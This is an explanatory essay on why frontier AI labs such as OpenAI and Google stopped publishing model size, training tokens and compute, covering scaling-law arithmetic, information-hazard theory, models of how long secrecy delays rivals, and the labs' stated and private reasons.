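# Why frontier AI labs withhold model size, data and compute, and whether it slows the spread of scaling knowledge

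## What training-scale details are, and how labs stopped publishing them

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's PaLM and Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude models. All three companies are frontier labs, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Until 2022, frontier labs usually published a new model's size and the amount of text used to train it, often in the first lines of the paper. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without either figure, citing competition and safety. Google stopped publishing the figures for its largest models the same year, and by 2026 all three companies normally withhold them.

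Labs may have stopped publishing these figures because they thought them dangerous, or because they did not want to help their rivals. If danger was the reason, withholding them is a hazard-reduction norm, a shared expectation that labs keep certain facts unpublished because publishing them would raise risk. Ordinary trade secrecy would look much the same from outside. A separate question is whether withholding the figures slowed diffusion, the spread of the ability to build a given kind of model from its first developer to others. This can be measured by the counterfactual delay, which is how much later other people learned or built something than they would have if the lab had published. Knowing a lab's motive doesn't settle this question. A lab can withhold a number because it sincerely thinks it dangerous and still see rivals work it out within months, while a secret kept for purely commercial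 reasons may happen to delay a dangerous actor.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Training-scale details are a model's parameter count (N), its number of training tokens (D), its training compute (C), and the rule the lab used to choose them.

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. These numbers start out random, so the model's first predictions are worthless. The training software feeds in text split into tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. It compares each prediction with the token that came next in the text, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

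N, D and C are tied together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper mostly by OpenAI staff, counted the operations. When a model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice that, another 4. So training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

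C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made large language models famous among researchers, is an easy case to work through, because Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put both inputs in print. It has 175 billion parameters and its training took 300 billion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

An appendix to the paper repeats the calculation with a more precise parameter count, 174.6 billion, which gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about ten years to finish them.

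The formula can also be used to find the number of training tokens or parameters. Dividing 3.15 × 10²³ by six times 175 billion gives 300 billion tokens, and dividing it by six times 300 billion gives 175 billion parameters. Any two of the numbers give the third, so a lab that wants to hide one has to hide at least two. It also has to be careful about disclosing hardware details, since multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the fraction of that speed the lab achieved and the length of the run gives C.

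The formula is approximate because it leaves out some arithmetic that depends on how much text the model reads at once, which Brown and colleagues put at typically under 10 per cent of the total. For Gopher, a model from Google's sister lab DeepMind with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10²³, so the formula is about an eighth too low. That error hardly matters when budgets differ by factors of ten. A more serious problem is that some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For those models, N is the number of active parameters, and using the total parameter count overstates the compute.

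### Scaling laws and the compute-optimal recipe

Researchers score a model in training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token; lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from parameters, data or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. In language models α is small. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute (in a version of the formula without a floor), ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. That is a poor rate of exchange, and the value of a scaling law lies elsewhere: in its regularity. A lab can train a handful of cheap small models, draw the curve through their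 losses, and read off roughly what an expensive large one will achieve. Nothing guarantees that the curve will continue, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such laws as local empirical models, with slopes that can differ from one experimental regime to another.

A compute budget doesn't settle how to spend it. The 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP that went into GPT-3 would also have paid for a model half the size on twice the text. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

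L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because some of what people write next is unpredictable. The term with N is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for too little training text. With 6ND fixed, shrinking one penalty enlarges the other, and the compute-optimal recipe is the split between N and D that minimizes the sum of the two penalties. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any new compute into a larger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

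Hiding the individual numbers gets harder still once outsiders know a lab's recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues tested theirs by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. If a lab keeps to that ratio, a model with N parameters has a token count D of 20N and training compute C of about 120N², so outsiders can work out all three numbers from any one of them.

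### The years of open numbers

The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 shows how much detail a leading lab was once willing to publish. For GPT-3 and seven smaller models, it gave the number of parameters and training tokens, the number of layers (96 in GPT-3), the width of each layer, the batch size and the learning rate. It also listed the sources of the training text and their weights in the mixture: 60 per cent filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22 per cent pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest books and Wikipedia. A table in the appendix gave the compute for all eight models and, for comparison, for nine models from other developers.

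Other labs published these figures too. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues could list the parameters and training tokens of five of the largest models then in existence, from several companies, alongside their own Chinchilla. Four of the five had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, although the largest of those four had three times the parameters of the smallest. This supported their argument, since anyone with the published figures could see that the field had been scaling up models without increasing the training data.

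Google announced PaLM a few days later, in April 2022. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) gave the parameter count, 540 billion, in the post's full title, and reported that the training run used 6,144 chips and 57.8 per cent of the hardware's arithmetic capacity. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of published models, also lists the token count, 780 billion. With these counts, the formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, eight times that of GPT-3.

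### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) appeared eleven months after PaLM. Its short section on scope describes GPT-4 as a Transformer (the standard design for language models since 2017) that learned to predict the next token from public data and data licensed from third parties, and that OpenAI then adjusted using human ratings of its answers. OpenAI ended the open period by leaving out the rest. It listed what it was withholding: the model's size and other details of its design, the chips and the amount of compute used in training, the method of training, and what it called "dataset construction". The list ends with the words "or similar".

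That list appears to cover every term in C ≈ 6ND. It includes model size (N) and training compute (C), and although it has no separate entry for the number of tokens (D), "dataset construction" or "or similar" presumably covers it. Without the hardware details, readers also can't estimate compute from the chips used and how long they ran. The rule for choosing N and D would fall under training method. Whether or not OpenAI's staff had the formula in mind, readers are left without any two of its values from which to calculate the third.

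OpenAI also withheld these details in interviews. Kahn (2023) spoke to several of the researchers on the day of the release for his Fortune report, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, but could not get the size of the model, the exact data, the number of chips or the carbon footprint. Jakub Pachocki, one of the technical staff, thought that GPT-4 was more accurate partly because it was bigger and had been trained on more data, but OpenAI would not say how much bigger it was.

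Yet the report has a whole section on scaling. A training run like GPT-4's is too large for engineers to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI wanted methods that behave the same way on small models as on big ones, and it tested whether it had them. Its staff trained a series of smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured the loss of each on a body of OpenAI's own program code that was not in the training data, and fitted a scaling law with a floor,

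L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative, so that loss falls as compute rises, and c is the floor. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any partial results from it, they extended the curve to GPT-4's compute and wrote down a prediction. OpenAI reported that the final loss matched it "with high accuracy". To get a sense of the distance: a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a seventh of what went into the smallest of the eight GPT-3 models.

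Because loss is an abstract measure, OpenAI also tried to predict a practical skill, programming. It used HumanEval, a public set of small programming problems scored by the share of attempts that produce a working program. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its score from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph covers only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI described the predictions for the other five as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It also acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict, such as performance on a task where earlier models had done worse as they got larger but GPT-4 did better.

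Neither graph has a FLOP figure on it. The horizontal axis is training compute "normalized so that GPT-4 is 1". A model with a hundredth of the compute sits at 0.01, whatever a hundredth amounts to. A little algebra shows why this gives nothing away. Write x for a model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. The formula aC^b + c then turns into a′x^b + c, with the same exponent and the same floor, and the absolute scale disappears into the new constant a′. A reader who recovered the curve perfectly from the graph would know how much each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss. The curve would fit a GPT-4 of 10²⁴ FLOP just as well as one of 10²⁶. (OpenAI did not print values for a, b and c in any case.)

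OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which nobody outside the company has. If it had used public text, outsiders could have compared the loss with those of models whose compute is known and made at least a crude guess at the compute used. Because the curve is a function of C alone, it also doesn't show how OpenAI divided C between parameters and tokens, which is the part of the recipe that a competitor with a fixed budget would most want.

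OpenAI did publish a GPT-4 result that reassured competitors about scaling. Kaplan and colleagues had found smooth trends in 2020, some across more than seven orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues had followed the compute trend for two more orders of magnitude with only slight departures. The GPT-4 result showed that the regularity still held in a newer and more capable model, well enough to forecast from runs that cost almost nothing by comparison. For a company deciding whether to spend heavily on one training run, that is valuable information, arguably more valuable than GPT-4's exact parameter count.

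### After GPT-4

PaLM and PaLM 2 show the change in disclosure within one company and product line. Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, thirteen months after PaLM. Its announcement, *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023), said the company's research had shown progress to be "not as simple as 'bigger is better'". Google named four sizes (Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn) but gave no exact figures for them, according to The Decoder's *Google introduces PaLM 2 and confirms Project Gemini*. CNBC, whose reporters had seen an internal figure of 3.6 trillion tokens, reported that Google was also unwilling to publish the amount of training data.

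The Gemini models followed in December. Google's technical report on them, *Gemini* (2023), describes some of the engineering in detail, including the arrangement of chips in groups of 4,096, the errors that faulty chips introduce without anyone noticing, and a rise from 85 to 97 per cent in the share of running time that went into useful work. It describes the hardware used to train Ultra, the largest model, only as "a large fleet" of accelerators. Google also disclosed that it had set the number of training tokens for the largest models using the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues, but it gave neither the parameter count nor the compute, so readers cannot apply that approach to estimate the number of tokens. Cyprus Mail's *Alphabet unveils long awaited Gemini AI model* (2023) reported a briefing in which Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, called Gemini the largest model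 the unit had helped make, again without giving a number.

Google made an exception for the two Nano models, stating their sizes as 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Nano runs on phones and similar devices, where a small size is a selling point and where Google would probably have struggled to hide the parameter count from anyone who examined the files.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | Source |
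|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | Brown and colleagues |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | *Transformer models* |
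| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | no figure | no figure | relative to itself only | OpenAI |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | no figure | no official figure | – | The Decoder; CNBC |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | no figure | no figure | – | Google |

Former OpenAI employees, including Kaplan and McCandlish, founded Anthropic. The company has withheld parameter and token counts for its Claude models since the first release in 2023.

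OpenAI changed the form of its publications as well as their content. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed the company's documents and found research-style papers for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but a mixture of product pages, release notes and system cards (documents mainly about safety testing and deployment) for most of the later models. They observed that newer models are used more widely, while OpenAI shares less detail about them for research. OpenAI still publishes numbers that customers need, such as the most text GPT-4.1 can handle at once, which is 1,047,576 tokens. It describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower one for harder reasoning, and a router that sends each request to one or the other, so GPT-5 has no single parameter count to disclose.

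### Numbers, weights, code and data

The timeline above covers only one narrow part of openness in AI, the publication of training-scale details. A lab can publish all of these details without releasing anything a user could run. For example, Google published PaLM's parameter count, and the token count was also public, but *Transformer models* lists PaLM as "closed source" because Google did not let others download it.

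In that case, the developer would mainly be withholding the weights, which are the parameters' values after training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The download reveals N, since anyone can count the numbers in the file, but D and C stay hidden unless the developer states them. Developers decide separately whether to release the training code and the training text. Brown and colleagues published the proportions of GPT-3's training mixture, so other developers knew what text to gather, but they still had to collect and filter it themselves.

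Someone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model, or retrain it for another purpose, at a tiny fraction of what the developer spent, whereas someone who has only N and D still has to pay for the entire training run. But those two numbers are much harder to protect than a file of hundreds of gigabytes. An employee can remember them and take them to a new job, and a rival with a modest budget for experiments may be able to work out good values of its own.

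## The theory: when keeping a number secret reduces danger

The argument that a true and useful fact can be too dangerous to publish is older than large language models. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogued such risks but did not try to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of publishing. His catalogue therefore does not justify secrecy in general, and a lab's case for withholding a particular number has to rest on who would use it and how.

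### Kinds of information hazard

Three of Bostrom's kinds of information hazard apply to training-scale details. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. GPT-4's parameter count would be a data hazard, if it is dangerous at all. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. "Bigger models trained on more text do better" is an idea of this sort. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already public. Anyone could read about scaling laws in 2020, but many more people learn that they are worth reading about when a product built on them becomes famous.

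The compute-optimal recipe is partly an idea and partly data. The idea, to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, fits in one sentence, so it is harder to keep secret than the fitted constants behind it.

Bostrom also classified hazards by the harm they do. An enemy hazard is the risk that information will strengthen someone who threatens us. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's private knowledge and weaken the firm's position. One number can create both hazards, since a lab that publishes its token count helps both reckless developers and careful competitors. A lab can therefore truthfully call a fact hazardous even when the main risk is to its own revenue.

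### The four conditions

Withholding a fact makes the world safer only if four things are true:

- The fact would save a follower real time or money.
- The follower cannot soon get it some other way.
- Faster followers make serious harm more likely.
- Someone uses the time gained to reduce the danger.

If any of these is false, the secret may still protect a company's profits, but it does nothing for safety.

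How much a published fact helps a follower depends on how capable the follower already is. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. In response to the debate that followed, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a group with too little skill or equipment can't apply a published result, while a very capable group would have found it anyway. Publication makes the most difference to groups in between, in what they called a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. The zone differs for each part of a publication. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model, code helps less skilled programmers, and a scientific insight helps strong research groups that narrowly missed it.

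Training-scale details would be most useful to a company or government with enough chips for one large training run but too few spare chips or experienced staff to find a good split between parameters and tokens beforehand. The figures would save it the cost of the experiments, or the much greater cost of a large run with a bad split. A lone criminal cannot use Chinchilla's parameter and token counts because he could not pay for the training run, and a frontier lab can run its own scaling experiments. Published figures can also mislead, since a follower who copied the leading labs before 2022 would have copied their mistake of training on too little text.

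Faster followers could make harm more likely by making models available to people who misuse them. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. In computer security it often helps defenders more, because once someone reports a flaw in a program, the maker writes a patch within weeks and most users receive it automatically. Misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. They described a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can hardly stop recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They deliberately left out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so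 a lab would have to weigh those separately.

The case for secrecy also seems to apply to training-scale details, though less strongly. Shevlane and Dafoe remarked that a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker, and a token count similarly does little to help someone defend against fake news or fraud. But it is also several expensive steps from helping an attacker, who must still train the model or wait for someone else to train it and release the weights.

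The argument for withholding is stronger for the other route to harm, racing. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expected openness about algorithms and research to leave computing power and data as the main differences between developers, so that more of them would be close to the front. A developer with a narrow lead cannot pause without losing it. If a system needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished, a lab that is a year ahead can do the work and still come first, but a lab that is three months ahead cannot. Safety measures that make a system slower or less capable can also lose a developer its narrow lead. Bostrom also argued that having more competitors near the front makes it likelier that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. In a more recent economic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as summarised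 in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms similarly shifts its resources towards speed.

But holding followers back may also create danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a repeated game in which unsafe actions paid more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe actions. If labs behave like these players, a secret that widens the leader's margin could make the leader safer but the followers more reckless. But the players risked their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether anyone would endanger the public to catch up.

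Whether secrecy reduces danger also depends on how the time it gains is used. A lab that gains four months and uses them to build its next, larger model has protected its lead without reducing the danger. Discussing military research in 2011, Bostrom suggested that a country well ahead of its enemies might do best to advance at the slowest pace that preserves an acceptable lead. Inventing faster might only hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons, because it may be impossible to keep secrets more than about one generation ahead of the enemy. By the same reasoning, secrecy makes AI safer if the leading lab slows down or does more safety work than it otherwise would. Governments and other defenders could also use the time, if they know they have it.

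### A model of the delay

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would get the knowledge even without the publication. The routes they list are independent discovery, sharing among attackers, and publication by someone else. A follower lab has much the same options. It can rediscover a withheld fact by experiment, learn it from a leak (for example, through a new employee who used to work for the leader), or read it in a rival's paper. Any one of these is enough, so secrecy delays the follower only until the first one happens.

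Suppose that the wait for rediscovery averages 12 months, the wait for a leak 18 months and the wait for a rival's publication 9 months. These numbers are illustrative, although researchers have since measured real delays for models such as GPT-3. Suppose too that the waits are independent and exponential, which means that the chance of the event in the coming month stays the same however long the follower has already waited. A wait averaging 12 months then corresponds to a rate of 1/12 per month, and the rates add:

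1/12 + 1/18 + 1/9 = 3/36 + 2/36 + 4/36 = 1/4

The combined rate is one event every 4 months, so the expected delay is 4 months, less than half the shortest of the three waits. The follower has an even chance of learning the fact within 2.8 months, and the secret has only a 5 per cent chance of lasting a year.

Bostrom used the same mathematics in a note to his 2017 paper. If one researcher finds a key idea at a rate of r per year, the probability of finding it within y years is 1 − e^(−ry), and n researchers together have a rate of rn. A follower that doubles its research staff would halve its wait for rediscovery from 12 months to 6, which in the example cuts the expected delay from 4 months to 3. Bostrom's note adds that when a project needs several independent ideas, the probability of having all of them by a given date is the product of the separate probabilities. Withholding several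 facts therefore causes a longer delay than withholding one, although parameters, tokens and compute amount to only two independent facts.

The expected delay also depends on what rivals do. If every rival stops publishing, only rediscovery and leaks remain:

1/12 + 1/18 = 5/36

If the whole industry keeps quiet, the expected delay rises to 36/5, or 7.2 months, compared with 4 months if one lab keeps quiet while its rivals go on publishing. Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to set that argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible way to design a norm for reducing hazards, but a lab that can't persuade its rivals to keep quiet too still gains only 4 months.

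Keeping a training fact secret can do little to delay a follower that is already waiting for hardware. If the follower must wait six months for its chips anyway, the secret delays its model only if the secret lasts longer than that. The probability of this is e^(−6/4), or 22 per cent, and a secret that survives six months lasts another 4 on average. The expected delay to the model is therefore 0.22 × 4, or about 0.9 months.

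The assumption of constant rates is too simple. Rediscovery takes at least as long as the experiments do, so its probability starts near zero and rises later. Leaks may become more likely as the leader pulls ahead, as Bostrom suggested in 2011 for military secrets. The routes aren't independent either, since a rival may publish because it has rediscovered the fact or heard it from a former employee. More realistic assumptions would change the figures, but a follower with several ways to learn a fact would still wait less, on average, than if it had only one.

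### The unilateralist's curse

Getting from 4 months to 7.2 requires every rival that holds the fact to keep quiet. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained why this is hard even for people with good intentions. They imagined several agents, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone, such as releasing a secret. Each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but their estimates may be wrong. It takes only one overly optimistic agent for the action to happen, so the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome for everyone.

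If each of N agents wrongly decides to act with probability p, the probability that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five labs know the same dangerous fact, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of publishing it. The probability that all five withhold it is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one publishes it. To bring that risk below 10 per cent, each lab's chance of publishing would have to fall to about 2 per cent.

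The hydrogen bomb is one of their historical examples. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the American magazine *The Progressive*, who believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, worked out the mechanism and published it.

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which holds that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence first or submit to a majority vote. They can also require a larger expected benefit before acting, and should require more as the number of agents grows. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next year.

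The three philosophers raised a historical objection themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had polled everyone with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the principle, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answered their own objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case some unilateral action brought them closer to the right amount. The reply is fair, but a lab must still judge for itself whether its field has too much deference or too little.

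The 67 per cent figure also depends on labs deciding independently and for the common good. Labs that hire from one another and read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the figure closer to 20 per cent. Commercial interest matters more. A company that expects to lose money by publishing may keep its probability of publishing far below 20 per cent without considering the danger, whereas one that wants to attract researchers or give its models away has a reason to publish. A norm of silence may therefore last because it is profitable, even among labs that sincerely call it a safety measure.

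### Objections and replies

Critics of withholding can point out that a working model already reveals the most important information, which is that scaling works. Bostrom himself observed in 2011 that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed. Anyone who used GPT-4 learned that a larger investment could buy a more capable model, whatever its technical report left out. But a follower persuaded by GPT-4 would still have to choose N and D, and a bad choice could waste much of the budget. Keeping these numbers secret therefore slows the follower only if they can't find a good recipe elsewhere, and Hoffmann and colleagues had published one a year before GPT-4 appeared.

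Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal it may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. OpenAI probably avoided most of this problem by withholding a list of details all at once, without revealing which mattered most.

The worry about power is harder to answer. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence in a few hands. Bostrom (2017) agreed that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he also pointed to the difficulty of getting many independent developers to coordinate, and the risk that one of them would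 release something nobody could defend against. A narrower reply is that publishing training-scale details would leave computing power as unequal as before, so the benefit would go mainly to other organisations that can afford large training runs. That might increase the number of leading companies from three to six or ten, which has some value, but it would not put frontier AI in the hands of the public.

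A lab might hope to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by being open early, when the stakes are low, and closing later. Bostrom thought this could work, since early results would have spread widely by the time they became dangerous. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever privately recommended a similar approach in a January 2016 email, later published in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). But Bostrom also pointed out that if a lab can withdraw its openness whenever it likes, other people cannot treat that openness as a promise to share the benefits.

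Secrecy may also hide risks from researchers outside the lab. Bostrom argued that developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outsiders could correct that bias, and may care more about safety because they have less to gain from the product. He recommended being open about safety techniques and helping external safety researchers, as long as this does not reveal too much else. Much of that research depends more on access to the model than on a token count, so a lab could withhold N and D and still let outsiders test the model. This arrangement works less well for researchers who study how risks change with scale, because they need the sizes, and for regulators who need to know which training runs to examine.

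Finally, uncertainty about rivals may make labs race harder. According to research cited in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a developer that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and raise the risk, while one that discovers it is far behind may give up and lower the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because a firm has less reason to hold back if it can't see whether its rival is doing so.

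Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, found the opposite. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out their model in detail. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and a lower level improves its chance of winning. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's, and the danger increases as they learn more about each other. A leader that knows exactly how close its rival is also knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead, which may be a great deal in a close race.

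These results conflict because the theoretical models describe different kinds of race, and there is no good way yet to tell which kind the real labs are in. But all the results concern knowledge of rivals' capabilities, and a company that sells access to an AI model reveals much of its capability to anyone who pays. Withholding a released model's size therefore probably does little to intensify or reduce racing. Withholding the compute figure for a model still in training could matter more, because rivals cannot try the model and the figure could be their best clue to how large an advance is coming.

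## What the labs said about their reasons

A lab may hide how much compute it uses to ease competition with other labs or to gain an advantage over them. Several people who made this decision have given their reasons in private emails, interviews, company posts and a stock-market filing. How much these statements reveal about motive depends on their audience and what the speaker stood to gain.

Probability theory offers a rough way to weigh such statements. Start with the odds that a lab's main motive was competition rather than safety. After hearing a statement, multiply those odds by

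P(statement | competition) / P(statement | safety)

which is the chance that a lab driven by competition would make the statement, divided by the chance that a lab driven by safety would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of labs that hide their figures out of caution would announce a safety reason, and that 80 per cent of labs that hide them from rivals would announce one too. Hearing the announcement then lowers the probability of a competitive motive from 50 per cent to 47. Now suppose an executive admits that competition mattered more. If 20 per cent of competitive labs would make that admission and only 2 per cent of cautious ones would, the probability rises from 50 per cent to 91. One admission against the speaker's interest can outweigh a good many flattering explanations.

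A lab may of course have both motives. The useful question is then whether either would have been enough without the other.

### OpenAI's founders in private

OpenAI's founders planned from the start to hold some things back. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through a lawsuit and by OpenAI itself, begins in May 2015, when Sam Altman, now the chief executive, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first. A month later he expected an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep. In November he proposed bylaws under which OpenAI would need its board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. OpenAI had no product at the time and no plan for one, so its leaders did not invent the safety argument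 for secrecy in 2023 to protect sales.

The same emails show that openness was useful to OpenAI. Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire. He thought the best way to become a leading research institution was to enter the field as a neutral group, eager to collaborate. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". OpenAI couldn't match its rivals on pay. In February 2016 it was offering new staff a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one person it wanted to hire was making $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. Researchers build their careers on published papers, so the freedom to publish presumably mattered to them.

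On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a complaint to his OpenAI co-founders. The sender's name is redacted in the published copy, but people usually identify him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He told Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world, and he pointed to an essay on the blog *Slate Star Codex* that made the case. If the sender was Hassabis, he had a competitive reason to object, because a rival that gave its technology away would have narrowed DeepMind's lead.

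Sutskever replied within the hour. He took the worry to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable very quickly. He argued that if this happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind, so it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

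Sutskever was writing to three colleagues and had no reason to expect anyone else to read the email, so it is good evidence of what he believed. The bad actor he imagined has plenty of chips and lacks only knowledge, and training-scale details would help that sort of follower most. But he was writing about the science of very advanced AI in general, and nothing in the email suggests that he had parameter counts in mind.

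If OpenAI published partly to attract staff, as the remark about recruitment suggests, it could have stopped once it was famous and rich enough to attract them in other ways, even without any new fear about publishing.

OpenAI's leaders tended to leave that remark out when they spoke in public. In March 2016 a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that giving research away was best for the world in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. This was Sutskever's position from January without the part about hiring. Nine years later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Ben Thompson asked whether the non-profit structure had also been a way to recruit against Google. Altman replied that the founders had just expected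 to be a research lab that put out papers.

### The Charter and GPT-2

In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI said that it still published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. This forecast is somewhat better evidence of OpenAI's motives than an explanation given afterwards, because OpenAI gave the reason before it had much to hide. But it also gave the company a respectable explanation for any later secrecy, whatever the real cause.

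OpenAI first acted on the forecast in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions for fear of misuse. It also withheld the training text and code. It released the larger versions one at a time over the next nine months, ending with the largest in November.

Yet OpenAI published the size of the full model, 1.5 billion parameters, on the first day, and the accompanying paper gave the sizes of all four versions. Although OpenAI was publicly worried about the model, it did not treat the parameter count as dangerous. This was sensible, because knowing the parameter count, unlike having the weights, does not let anyone run the model.

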